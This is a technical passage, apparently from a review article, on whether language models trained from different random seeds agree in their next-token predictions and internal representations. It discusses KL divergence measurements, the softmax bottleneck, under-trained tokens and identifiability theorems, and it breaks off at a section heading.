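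Van der Wal and colleagues first compared the models' answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On two sets of science questions, kappa between models trained from different seeds peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 training steps, then settled near 0.5. With four equally common answers, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer about 62 per cent of the time. They suspect that the early peak occurred because all the models chose the same wrong answers.

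Two models can also choose the same answer with quite different probabilities, so this is only an indirect test of the theorem's premise.

### How seeds converge and diverge during training

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full distributions. They took five PolyPythia seeds (1, 3, 5, 7 and 9) at each size and ran checkpoints from all stages of training on 4,662 tokens of held-out Pile text. At every position they computed the KL divergence between pairs of seeds, then averaged. The average went through four phases:

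| Training steps | KL divergence between seeds | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost constant | Nearly equal probabilities for all tokens |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Overall token frequencies, whatever the context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | The first predictions that depend on context |
| 2,000 onwards | Falls slowly, and faster in larger models | Increasingly good predictions from context |

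The smallest models hardly improve in the last phase and end up disagreeing about as much as they did before training. The phase begins around when induction heads form. These are parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may stabilise training, but their only evidence is the timing. They also warn that the learning rate was still rising during the early phases, which may have affected the pattern.

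In the third phase, the predictions of models trained with different seeds grow apart even though each model's loss keeps falling. This is possible because the predictions start the phase close together and far from the true distribution. Suppose two contexts are equally common, and only "mat" or "floor" can follow them. The true probability of "mat" is 0.9 in the first context and 0.1 in the second. Two models that have learned only the overall frequencies give "mat" a probability of 0.5 in both contexts, so the KL divergence between them is zero and each has an excess loss of 0.37 nats. Now one model learns the first context perfectly and the other learns the second. Each model's excess loss halves to 0.18 nats, but the divergence between them rises to 0.44 nats. It returns to zero only when both models have learned both contexts.

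A falling loss therefore doesn't imply growing agreement. Two models have to agree closely only when both are already close to the true distribution.

### Rare words and content words

The average hides large differences between positions in the text. When Fehlauer and colleagues sorted positions by the token that actually came next, they found that seeds agreed well where it was a frequent token. Where it was a rare one, they disagreed more at the end of training than at the start. (Untrained models agree fairly well, because they all give every token about the same tiny probability.)

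Seeds also agreed more before function words, such as determiners, pronouns and prepositions, than before nouns, adjectives and verbs. In the 410-million-parameter models, the disagreement before nouns ended up about as large as before training, or larger. Seeds agreed more before verbs than before nouns, especially before simple forms such as the past tense. A regression that included both frequency and part of speech supported these results.

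Models trained from different seeds also agreed strongly on tokens to which the trained model assigned a probability near 1, but among tokens with a surprisal (−log probability) above 1 bit, the level of surprisal made little difference to agreement. Many of the positions with the least disagreement were word endings such as "ptions" and "oration", which the start of the word largely determines. Among the examples that Fehlauer and colleagues list, the largest divergence is more than 200 times the smallest.

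This is a problem for theorems about latent concepts, because text expresses topic and sentiment largely through content words. For example, "violinist" indicates more about the topic than "the" does. The average KL divergence includes many positions where grammar or spelling nearly determines the next token, so it understates the disagreement at the positions that matter most for such concepts. Tense is a partial exception because English marks it with verb forms and auxiliaries, on which models trained from different seeds agree better.

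### How large the disagreement is

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, put many kinds of model comparison on one scale. They computed the log probability that each model gives to each of 10,000 passages x from the Pile, averaging 972 bytes, and estimated the KL divergence between models i and j as half the variance of the difference across passages:

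$$\mathrm{KL}(p_i,p_j)\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_x\big[\log p_i(x)-\log p_j(x)\big]$$

The method requires only the probabilities of whole passages, so it works for models with different tokenisers. The table gives the estimates in bits per byte.

| Comparison | Estimated KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Pythia 410M, different seeds | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B | 0.21 |
| Pythia 410M and 1B | 0.28 |
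| Pythia 410M and 6.9B | 1.7 |
| Before and after fine-tuning, median of 66 pairs | 0.40 |
| Before and after rounding weights to 8 bits, median of 50 models | 0.44 |
| Random pairs of public models, median | 2.2 |

Kishino and colleagues put the entropy of the text at about 0.71 bits per byte. This is an upper bound, because it is the lowest loss that any of their models reached. The divergence between seeds, 0.11 bits per byte, is about a sixth of that. At 4.7 bytes per token, the average for Pythia on web text, the divergence is about 0.36 nats per token. When a token is drawn from one model, the other model typically gives it about 70 per cent of the probability that the first does.

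The larger figures in the table are probably much higher than the true KL divergences, because the variance also rises when one model's advantage differs from passage to passage. Suppose a large model's loss is lower than a small one's by 0.1 bits per byte on half the passages and by 0.2 on the other half. Its average advantage is 0.15, but the variation between passages alone adds 0.84 to the estimate. On recent web text, the losses that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report for Pythia models of 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters differ by about 0.14 bits per byte, which is hard to reconcile with a divergence of 1.7. Models that differ only in their seed are about equally good, so this problem should affect them much less.

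Kishino and colleagues also calculated the figure for seeds without seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, whose loss spiked during training. Van der Wal and colleagues had identified these two runs as the only outliers in accuracy, and Kishino and colleagues found that both diverge from the other seeds significantly more than the other seeds diverge from each other.

Fehlauer and colleagues kept seed 3, which appears in four of their ten pairs at that size. If those four pairs diverged twice as much as the others, the average would be 40 per cent higher than without seed 3. Ordinary runs of this size therefore probably agree more than the results suggest, and the gain from smaller to larger models is probably bigger too. The finding about nouns comes from the same models, so one bad run may account for part of it.

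### Seeds of larger models

The largest PolyPythias models have 410 million parameters, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared models with up to 9.7 billion parameters trained from different seeds. They measured the spread, which is the KL divergence from the pooled prediction to the members, not the divergence between two members. When the differences are small, the divergence between two independent members is about twice the spread, once the spread is corrected for the small number of members. This is because the divergence from the members' centre to one member is half the variance of that member's log probabilities around the centre, and the difference between two independent members has twice that variance.

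By this conversion, 410-million-parameter Pythia models trained from different seeds differ by about 0.09 bits per byte on recent web text, close to the 0.11 that Kishino and colleagues found on the Pile with a different method. DataDecide models with 1.3 billion parameters differ by about 0.06, and Delphi models with 9.7 billion by about 0.05. A pair of 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models differs by about 0.07, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues left this pair out of their main fits because the second model has so little documentation. Disagreement shrinks with size, as expected from the scaling exponents, but is still well above zero at 9.7 billion parameters.

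In Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' small character-level models, changing both the initial weights and the data order produced only about 4 per cent more disagreement than changing the initial weights alone. Two models trained on the same text in the same order can therefore disagree almost as much as fully independent runs. Between similar-sized Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, disagreement fell steeply over the first 16 tokens of context but changed little from there to 32,768 tokens.

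### Why high correlations don't settle the matter

Some results seem to show much closer agreement, even between different architectures. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained six seeds each of a Pythia transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model. Mamba and RWKV do not use the attention mechanism that transformers use. All 18 models had the same tokeniser, and models with the same seed read the same text in the same order. Michaelov and colleagues compared the log probabilities that the models gave to words in about 78,000 sentence contexts. From step 80 onwards, the correlation was at least 0.93, both between seeds and between architectures.

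By step 80, however, the models had trained on only about 42 million tokens and had learned little beyond the frequencies of words. Even all 4,000 training steps covered only about 2 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of what the Pythia models were trained on. Michaelov and colleagues also found that word frequency, the frequency of short word sequences, and similarity in meaning to the context together explain up to 98 per cent of the variance in models' log probabilities. Any two models that have learned these regularities will make highly correlated predictions.

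Two models' log probabilities can also differ substantially at a correlation of 0.93, because log probabilities vary widely from word to word. If their standard deviation is 3 nats in both models, the differences between the models have a standard deviation of about 1.1 nats, or a factor of about three in probability.

Two models can have perfectly correlated log probabilities and still predict different distributions. Fehlauer and colleagues give the example of two models that use only word frequencies and differ only in temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax. Suppose one model always gives "mat", "floor" and "couch" the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the other has logits twice as large, which gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Their log probabilities lie exactly on a straight line, so the correlation is 1, but the KL divergence from the first model to the second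 is 0.16 nats. Conversely, two untrained models have almost uncorrelated log probabilities but similar distributions, because both are close to uniform.

The temperature example also shows that the divergence between two models can be large even when their representations differ only by a linear transformation. Doubling every embedding doubles every logit, but the new embeddings are still a linear transformation of the old ones.

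### Models trained further after pretraining

All the seed comparisons above use base models, which have only learned to predict text. Most people use models that developers have trained further, on examples of good answers or by reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of responses that earn a high reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes this stage as redistributing probability within the pretrained distribution, because a KL penalty keeps the model close to where it started. With r for the reward of a response y to a prompt x, and β for the strength of the penalty, the best possible model under this objective is

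$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

This distribution equals the base distribution only if all possible responses to a prompt earn the same reward. Suppose a perfect base model gives two responses the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and β is 0.5. A developer whose reward is 1 point higher for the second response would raise that response's probability from 0.4 to 0.83. A developer with the opposite preference would lower it to 0.08. The two developers would end up with very different models even though both started from the true distribution and optimised perfectly.

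How far fine-tuning shifts a real model's next-token distribution depends on the training method. *Rebellious Student* (2026) compared base and fine-tuned models token by token using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) gives two reasons to prefer this measure. It is symmetric, and it can't exceed log 2, so a few extreme tokens can't dominate the average. In *Rebellious Student*, two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and RLSD, left the distribution nearly unchanged at most positions and mainly raised the probability of tokens that were already likely under the base model. A third method, RLRT, changed the distribution at far more positions.

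Further training can make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. *BehaviorBox* (2025) found that perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was more than 4 points higher for Llama-2-7B-Chat than for its base model, and nearly 3 points higher for a post-trained version of OLMo-7B than for its base model. The Llama chat model was still better at predicting some kinds of text, including conversational phrases, while its base model was better on source attributions and archival formatting.

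The text these models write also becomes less like human writing. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compared how unpredictable human and model-written stories are. The gap in log loss was significantly larger for instruction-tuned models than for their base models in 18 of 22 comparisons, and for reasoning models in all six.

Post-training does not train models to match the distribution of text, so we can no longer expect two post-trained models to become identical by both approaching that distribution.

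## Is a finite body of text diverse enough for the proofs?

Large language models very probably meet the diversity condition exactly, because tens of thousands of token vectors can easily span a few thousand dimensions. This is only weak assurance, though, because in some models a few directions hardly affect any logit, and two models with nearly equal predictions can still differ widely along them. A separate problem with finite text is that almost every long context occurs only once, so a model can approach the lowest possible training loss by memorising the text, without predicting new text well.

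### Counting dimensions

The usual argument for diversity is that a language model's vocabulary has many more tokens than its representations have dimensions. The largest GPT-2, for example, has 50,257 tokens and a width of 1,600. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) concludes from numbers like these that GPT-2 easily satisfies the diversity condition.

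The count shows only that enough independent vectors can exist. A better reason to think they do exist is that training starts from random weights. Random vectors span the space with probability 1 if there are at least as many of them as dimensions, and ordinary training should not push 50,000 of them exactly into a common hyperplane.

The final LayerNorm in GPT-2 and Pythia does remove a dimension exactly. It subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their spread, multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned offset. After the subtraction the coordinates sum to zero, so differences between embeddings span at most m − 1 dimensions. The 2025 definition requires these differences to span all m, so no model with a LayerNorm before its output layer can meet it. Nielsen and colleagues' 2026 paper requires only that the embeddings themselves span the space,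 and the learned offset normally supplies the missing dimension.

Exact rank also tells us little about models that are only nearly equal. Suppose a model has width 2, and its unembedding differences from "couch" are (1, 0) for "mat" and (1, 0.01) for "floor". The proof of linear identifiability puts them side by side in a matrix:

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0.01\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix L has determinant 0.01, so it is invertible. Its singular values, which measure how much it stretches vectors along perpendicular directions, are 1.41 and 0.007. The diversity condition requires only that both are nonzero.

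With these unembeddings, a context with embedding (1, 1) has log-odds of 1 for "mat" and 1.01 for "floor". If a second model with the same unembeddings has log-odds of 1 and 1.06, its embedding is (1, 6). Yet the probabilities of the three words differ by little more than 0.01 between the models, and the KL divergence is 0.0003 nats, about a thousandth of that between two Pythia seeds. If errors of this size vary from context to context, the second coordinates of the two models can be almost unrelated.

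The relevant quantity is how much the logits vary along a direction over real contexts, which depends on the spread of the embeddings as well as on the unembeddings. The singular values of the unembeddings are therefore not enough on their own. For example, if we divide the second coordinate of every embedding by 100 and multiply the second coordinate of every unembedding by 100, L no longer looks nearly singular, but the predictions stay the same. For this reason, the error bounds for cases that nearly meet the theorems' assumptions use the covariance of the logits.

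### Measured spectra

Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, measured the singular values of the unembedding matrix in ten models: seven Pythia models, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. Xu first multiplied the weights of the final normalisation into the matrix and removed the components that cannot affect the prediction. The singular values decline smoothly. The mean square of the smallest 5 per cent is 0.31 to 0.41 times that of all the values, so a typical value in this group is more than half the overall root mean square.

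Only the Qwen models have singular values near zero, with three in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and two in the 8-billion-parameter one. These arise because the final normalisation multiplies a few coordinates by nearly zero, so the predictions hardly constrain what those coordinates contain. Before that multiplication, the coordinates vary a great deal and account for about 40 per cent of the variation within the bottom 5 per cent of directions.

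GPT-2 Small has more such directions. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that the singular values of its unembedding matrix drop to nearly zero around the 755th of 768. Some neurons in the last layer write almost entirely into the remaining dozen or so directions, which lengthens the residual stream vector without directly changing the logits. LayerNorm then divides the whole vector by its standard deviation, which is now larger, so the logits shrink and the prediction becomes less confident.

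These directions are therefore useful, but their use makes them a poor fit for linear identifiability. The normalised vector always has the same length before LayerNorm applies its learned weights and offset, so the length of its part in the near-null directions is a nonlinear function of the rest. This is a small but real example of the freedom that Marconato and colleagues describe for coordinates that do not affect the predictions.

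*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports larger near-null spaces, with 40 of 768 dimensions in GPT-2 and 2.34 per cent of dimensions in each of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-1.4B and Phi-1.5. It describes the cut-off as a sharp drop in the singular values, but the identical percentage in four models suggests that the cut-off was a fixed fraction of the dimensions. Xu found no near-zero singular values in Pythia-1.4B, so the larger figures probably include many directions whose singular values are small but not near zero.

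Weak directions can also strongly affect a model's predictions. Xu replaced each context's component in the bottom 5 per cent of directions with its average and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same length. The replacement moved the logits less than the random changes did, but it changed the predicted distribution several times as much, measured by KL divergence. The most probable token changed in 25 to 48 per cent of contexts, compared with 10 to 29 per cent for random changes.

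A singular value counts all tokens equally, while a prediction depends mostly on a few likely ones. After "the cat sat on the", a small change in the logit of "mat" relative to "floor" affects the prediction more than large changes in the logits of thousands of implausible words. The directions with the smallest singular values carry much of the difference between the most likely tokens, so close agreement in KL divergence can constrain these directions better than their singular values suggest. The effect is uneven, though, as a tenth of the contexts accounted for most of the extra loss.

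A few directions at the other end of the spectrum have much larger singular values than the rest. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) reports that the two largest are 410 and 107 in Gemma-2-2B, 135 and 23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 22 and 11 in GPT-OSS-120B. Miyashita did not subtract the average unembedding, so part of the largest value may come from a component that all tokens share and that does not affect the softmax output.

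### Tokens that hardly occur in training

The count of 50,000 tokens also holds only if training has given each token a meaningful unembedding. Developers usually build the vocabulary from a separate, smaller collection of text, so it can contain tokens that rarely appear in the training text. GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, has fragments of usernames. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) looked for such under-trained tokens in many models.

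Each training step raises the logit of the token that came next and lowers the others. If a token never comes next, its logit is only lowered. All such tokens receive similar updates, so their unembeddings come to point in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo used this, along with the size of the input vectors, to pick the 2 per cent of each vocabulary that looked most likely to be under-trained. They then prompted the model to repeat each of these tokens and counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1 per cent.

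| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 |

Under-trained tokens typically make up 0.1 to 1 per cent of a model's vocabulary. The share is lower in GPT-NeoX, whose developers built the vocabulary from the same text they used for training. Land and Bartolo's method of flagging suspicious tokens misses few under-trained ones. When they tested nearly the whole vocabulary of one OLMo model, they found 191 under-trained tokens, and 175 of these were among the 993 tokens the method had flagged.

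There are too few under-trained tokens to affect the rank. Without its 556, Llama 3 8B still has more than 30 times as many tokens as dimensions. But if several of the m tokens chosen for the matrix L are under-trained, their columns are almost parallel and L is nearly singular. One can choose other tokens, but the theorem's premise still covers every token, including those whose probabilities reflect little except their absence from the training data. The problem also extends, to a lesser degree, to ordinary rare words, because in OLMo the indicators of under-training tracked token frequency across its full range.

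Miyashita later identified an already known token of this kind in GPT-OSS-120B using only the output matrix. *GlitchPatch* (2026) repairs such tokens by changing how text is split into tokens. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the unembeddings stay the same.

### The softmax bottleneck

Diversity requires enough independent directions in the model, but the text can also have more of them than the model can represent. Yang and colleagues described this problem, called the softmax bottleneck, in 2018. The true log-odds of each token against a reference token form a table with a row for every context and a column for every token. A model of width m computes each entry as a dot product f(x)·d(y), so its table has rank at most m. If the true table has a higher rank, no model of that width can match it. In the earlier example of three contexts that each favour a different one of three tokens,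 the table has rank 2, so a model needs a width of at least 2.

A perfect predictor of width m can be diverse only if the true table has rank exactly m. If the rank is higher, no perfect predictor of that width exists. If it is lower, perfect predictors exist but none is diverse, and only the extended theorem of Marconato and colleagues applies. Developers choose the width for cost and performance, so an exact match would be a coincidence.

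Nobody can measure the rank of the true table, and it is undefined if some continuations are impossible, because their log-odds are infinite. But the bottleneck is less restrictive than the gap between 1,600 and 50,257 suggests. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that a model of width 2 can give the most likely token in every context its correct probability, to any precision, however large the vocabulary. One way is to space the unembeddings evenly around a circle and point each context's embedding at the unembedding of its most likely token. The longer the embedding, the higher that token's probability. The other tokens' probabilities follow from their positions on the circle and will usually be wrong. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) accordingly describes the bottleneck as a partial limit in practice.

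Godey and Artzi argue that the narrow output layer does more harm during training. The training loss determines how each of the 50,000 logits should change, but this signal has to pass back through the output layer to reach the rest of the network. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 models, the signal shrank by 95 to 99 per cent as it did so. Much of this reduction is unavoidable because no change to an embedding can move all the logits independently. The percentage alone therefore does not show how much worse the model becomes.

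Their training experiments are more informative. They trained models of about 2 billion parameters with identical transformers, but limited the rank of the output layer to different values between 32 and 4,096. The model with rank 4,096 reached the rank-32 model's final loss with about a sixteenth as much text. This comparison mixes the two effects, because a rank of 32 also limits which distributions the model can represent.

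A second experiment separates what a model can represent from what training can find. Each sequence in a toy language consists of one repeated symbol, and a transformer of width 576 can in principle predict it almost perfectly with any number of symbols. But training became harder as the vocabulary grew, and with 131,072 symbols it failed at every learning rate tested. So training may not find the true distribution even when the model class contains it.

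### Are real logits low-rank?

If the true log-odds table were close to low-rank, the bottleneck would cause little error. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found something like this in the predictions of trained models. A model's output layer forces its next-token table to have low rank, so they built a larger table whose rank is not limited by the width of that layer. Each row is a history h, each column is a pair of a possible future f and a token z, and each entry is the centred logit of z after h followed by f.

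They computed tables with about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, keeping 50 likely tokens for each future, for OLMo, Llama and Gemma transformers and a Mamba model. The singular values fell roughly as a power law:

$$\sigma_i\approx C\,i^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent α was usually slightly above 1/2, and was 0.536 for OLMo-7B. When α is above 1/2, the sum of the squared singular values converges, so a fixed rank achieves a given relative accuracy however large the table is, whereas below 1/2 the rank needed for high accuracy grows in proportion to the table's size.

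However, an exponent just above the threshold indicates only weak low-rank structure. If the law with α = 0.536 held for an unlimited table, about half of the sum of the squared singular values would lie beyond the first 8,500 directions, leaving aside the largest value, which was excluded from the fit. Reducing the remainder to a tenth would take tens of trillions of directions. Low-rank tables may still do better at matching probabilities, and the KL divergence between the model and its approximation fell steadily up to rank 500. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) assumes exact low rank, meaning that every such table has rank at most d. This idealises the measurements.

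These measurements were made on models rather than on text. Two findings suggest that the structure comes at least partly from the text: an untrained OLMo-1B had an exponent of only 0.37, and linear relations between histories in one model largely held in others. But a model that had failed to learn many rare, independent distinctions would also look low-rank, so we cannot infer that the true table is low-rank.

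### Contexts that occur only once

Training on a finite sample is a problem even if the model class contains the true distribution. If a context occurs many times, the training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the observed frequencies, which approach the true ones. If it occurs once, the loss is lowest when the observed token has probability 1. A softmax can approach 1 but never reach it, so the training loss of a model that can memorise has no exact minimiser.

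Suppose "the cat sat on the" occurs once in the training text, followed by "mat". With the same true probabilities as before, a perfect predictor's average loss on new text is 0.83 nats. A model that assigns probability 0.98 to "mat" and 0.01 each to "floor" and "couch" has a training loss of 0.02, but its average loss on new text is 1.53. As the training loss approaches zero, the loss on new text grows without limit.

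This memorising is possible even with a narrow output layer. With its unembeddings arranged on a circle, a model of width 2 can give any chosen token in each context a probability close to 1. A low training loss also doesn't determine the representation. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) prove that if each distinct input has one label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to zero training loss with embeddings that are far from linearly related.

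The usual reply is that developers train large models mostly on text that the model has not yet processed. For a fresh example (X, Y) and current weights θ, the expected gradient is the gradient of the true loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta(Y\mid X)\big]=\nabla_\theta L(q_\theta)$$

Each step in a single pass therefore follows the gradient of the loss on new text, apart from random noise, even though every context comes with only one token. This holds only if the weights θ do not depend on the example. On a second pass they do, because the first pass fitted them to that text. Duplicate documents cause the same problem within a single pass.

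The harm from repetition depends on the size of the model, the amount of text and the regularisation. One remedy is stronger weight decay, which Kim and colleagues used on scarce text. The practical warning sign is a loss on training text well below the loss on new text.

Even for a single pass, the reply concerns only the direction of each step, and a finite number of steps may not reach the optimum. If the model stored a separate embedding for every context, each long context would get one noisy update and its prediction would stay poor. Predictions become accurate only because the network treats similar contexts alike.

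### Meaning that appears and then fades

Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) asked in *Structure Before Collapse* how a network comes to treat similar contexts alike when every context has only one observed label. The theory of neural collapse instead predicts that, with equally common labels and enough training, all contexts with the same label will end up with the same embedding, and different labels will be equally far apart, whatever they mean.

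They trained small transformers for 10,000 passes on three toy languages, with one prediction per sequence:

- In the first, a context such as "768 dark-red small-circle" has the label "red-circle". There are 800 contexts, each with its own number, and eight labels that combine two colours with four shapes.
- In the second, simple sentences have a subject and a verb whose hidden classes together determine the class of the object.
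- In the third, brackets mark the tree structure of a sequence, and the last symbol must belong to the same category as an earlier symbol whose position depends on the tree.

Zhao and colleagues computed the dot product between every pair of embeddings and correlated the resulting matrix with two others. One counts the hidden attributes that two contexts share, and the other records only whether their labels are the same. For the second language, they used a version of the label matrix adjusted for unequal label frequencies. In all three languages, the correlation with shared attributes rose early and later fell, while the correlation with labels kept growing. In the first language, the correlation with shared attributes came close to 1 for some models before falling. The pattern was the same when pairs with the same label were left out, so the early structure was more than a grouping by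 label.

The first language shows why a low training loss does not determine the geometry of the embeddings. In the idealised early stage, the embedding of a red circle is a vector for red plus a vector for circle, and the eight embeddings span five dimensions. In the idealised collapsed stage, they span seven. Both arrangements can bring the training loss arbitrarily close to zero, but no invertible linear map turns one into the other.

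The third language is closest to the problem of finite samples. Any symbol of the right category can come last, so the true distribution is the same for all contexts in a category. Early in training, the geometry groups contexts by category, which matches this distribution. Further training moves the model away from the true distribution and towards the one symbol that followed each context in the training data. In the first language, by contrast, the attributes fully determine the label, so the collapse is not a sampling error.

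In the third language, the categories were still faintly visible after 10,000 passes, especially in narrow models. In the first language, earlier layers could keep the semantic structure after the last layer had largely lost it. Zhao and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall of the semantic structure in a much simpler model that adds up word vectors and scales the sum to length 1. Without the scaling, the model had the semantic geometry at the end of training.

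Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the same happens in a single pass over fresh text. Language models also differ from the toy setting in two ways that work against collapse. Short contexts recur with different next tokens, which gives the model direct evidence of what those tokens have in common. The standard collapsed geometry, in which all labels are equally far apart, also needs about as many dimensions as labels, so GPT-2's tokens could not all fit it in 1,600 dimensions.

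## Can two models predict almost alike and still represent text differently?

Yes. Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that the KL divergence between two models of the softmax form can be arbitrarily small even when their embeddings are far from being linear transformations of each other. This is possible because large changes in the logits of very unlikely tokens can rearrange a whole representation while barely affecting the KL divergence. The theorem shows that such pairs of models exist, but there is less evidence on whether training produces them.

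### An example with four tokens

In one model of width 2, the unembeddings of four tokens all have length ρ, with "mat" pointing east, "floor" north, "couch" west and "rug" south. Every context has an embedding of length 1 that points the same way as its most likely next token. In a second model, two tokens are swapped, so that "couch" points south and "rug" points west. The embeddings of contexts whose most likely next token is "couch" now also point south, and those of contexts whose most likely next token is "rug" point west.

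With ρ = 10, the two models make these predictions in a context that calls for "couch":

| Token | Logit, original | Logit, swapped | Probability, original | Probability, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| couch | 10 | 10 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| rug | 0 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| floor | 0 | −10 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 |
| mat | −10 | 0 | 0.000000002 | 0.00005 |

The logits of "floor" and "mat" differ by 10, but the KL divergence is only 0.0005 nats, and it is the same for the other three kinds of context. With ρ = 3 the divergence would be 0.13 nats, and it falls towards zero as ρ grows.

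No linear map turns the original embeddings into the swapped ones. Contexts that call for "mat" point east in both models, so the map would have to keep east fixed, and therefore west too. But contexts that call for "couch" move from west to south. If the four kinds of context are equally common, the mean CCA is 0.5 for every ρ, because one canonical correlation is 1 and the other is 0.

The difference would matter to anyone looking for concepts in the embeddings. In the original model, "mat" and "rug" are neighbours, so a straight line separates contexts that call for a floor covering from the rest. In the swapped model, "mat" and "rug" lie opposite each other, with "floor" and "couch" on either side, so no straight line separates those contexts from the rest.

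Both models comfortably meet the diversity condition. A near-singular matrix L can also let embeddings differ with little increase in KL divergence, but neither model has a weak direction.

### The general construction

The theorem covers any width m of at least 2 and any vocabulary of at least m + 1 tokens. Nielsen and colleagues build the pairs of models as follows:

1. Give all unembeddings the same length ρ and different directions.
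2. Give each context an embedding that makes a smaller angle with one unembedding than with any other. That token is the context's top token.
3. For the other model, permute the unembeddings among the tokens.
4. Move each context's embedding so that it keeps its length and its angle to the unembedding of its top token.
5. Increase ρ in both models and leave the embeddings as they are.

Write c for the length of a context's embedding, θ(y) for its angle to the unembedding of token y, and ŷ for its top token. The softmax formula then becomes

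$$p(\hat y\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{y\neq\hat y}\exp\big(-c\rho\,[\cos\theta(\hat y)-\cos\theta(y)]\big)}$$

Every difference of cosines in the sum is positive, so each exponential shrinks to zero as ρ grows and the top token's probability approaches 1. The same happens in the permuted model, so the top token's contribution to the KL divergence goes to zero. For any other token, the gap between the two models' log probabilities may grow, but at most in proportion to ρ, while the token's probability falls exponentially. The token's contribution to the KL divergence is the product of the two, so it also goes to zero.

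The embeddings do not depend on ρ, so the error of the best linear fit between them stays the same as ρ changes. Nielsen and colleagues show that some choice of permutation makes this error nonzero. They also note that if no two contexts share an embedding in either model, at least one of the two embedding functions must be discontinuous. In the four-token example, two contexts on either side of the boundary between "floor" and "couch" can have almost identical embeddings in the original model but embeddings nearly a right angle apart in the swapped one.

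Nielsen and colleagues also simulated such pairs in two dimensions, with the unembeddings evenly spaced around a circle:

| Length of unembeddings | KL divergence (nats) | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

A mean CCA this close to zero means the embeddings have almost no linear relation. Two 410-million-parameter Pythia models that differ only in their seed diverge by about 0.36 nats per token. The simulated pair's divergence is already smaller than that at length 6, and thousands of times smaller at length 18. So even if developers reduced the divergence between seeds to a ten-thousandth of a nat, that alone would not guarantee similar representations.

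### The price of changing an unlikely token

Suppose one model gives "violinist" a probability of one in a million after "the cat sat on the", and another gives it one in a billion. The token's logit, relative to the others, differs between the models by log 1,000, or about 6.9. But the KL divergence from the first model to the second is only about 6 millionths of a nat, and in the opposite direction it is about 1 millionth.

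The same change would affect the predictions far more if the token were likely. If "mat" has a probability of 0.5 and its logit falls by 6.9 relative to the others, its probability drops to 0.001. The KL divergence from the original distribution to the changed one is then 2.8 nats, nearly half a million times as large as for the unlikely token.

For small changes in the logits, the KL divergence is about half their variance, with each token weighted by its probability. The proof of linear identifiability uses no such weights. It recovers the embedding from the log-odds of m chosen tokens, and a likely token counts for no more than an unlikely one. If the log-odds of these tokens differ between the two models by a vector e(x), the equation in the proof becomes

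$$f(x)=A\,f'(x)+L^{-\top}e(x).$$

The last term is the departure from a linear relation, which *Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity Through Identifiability* (Nielsen, Gresele and Dittadi, 2024) had already described in terms of differences in log-likelihood. A small KL divergence keeps an entry of e(x) small only if both the chosen token and the reference token are reasonably likely in that context.

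In a large vocabulary, few tokens are likely in any given context. If a handful of plausible tokens have 99 per cent of the probability, the other 50,000 share 1 per cent, an average of one in five million each. Even changing the logits of all these unlikely tokens at once can have little effect on the KL divergence. Suppose the unlikely tokens together have a probability of 0.1 per cent, and their logits differ between two models by random amounts with a standard deviation of 1. The KL divergence is then only about 0.0007 nats, although nearly every logit has changed.

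If every token had a minimum probability, then in principle two models could not predict almost alike and still represent text differently, but the guarantee that Nielsen and colleagues derived from this condition in 2026 is too weak to help in practice.

### Near-perfect training loss

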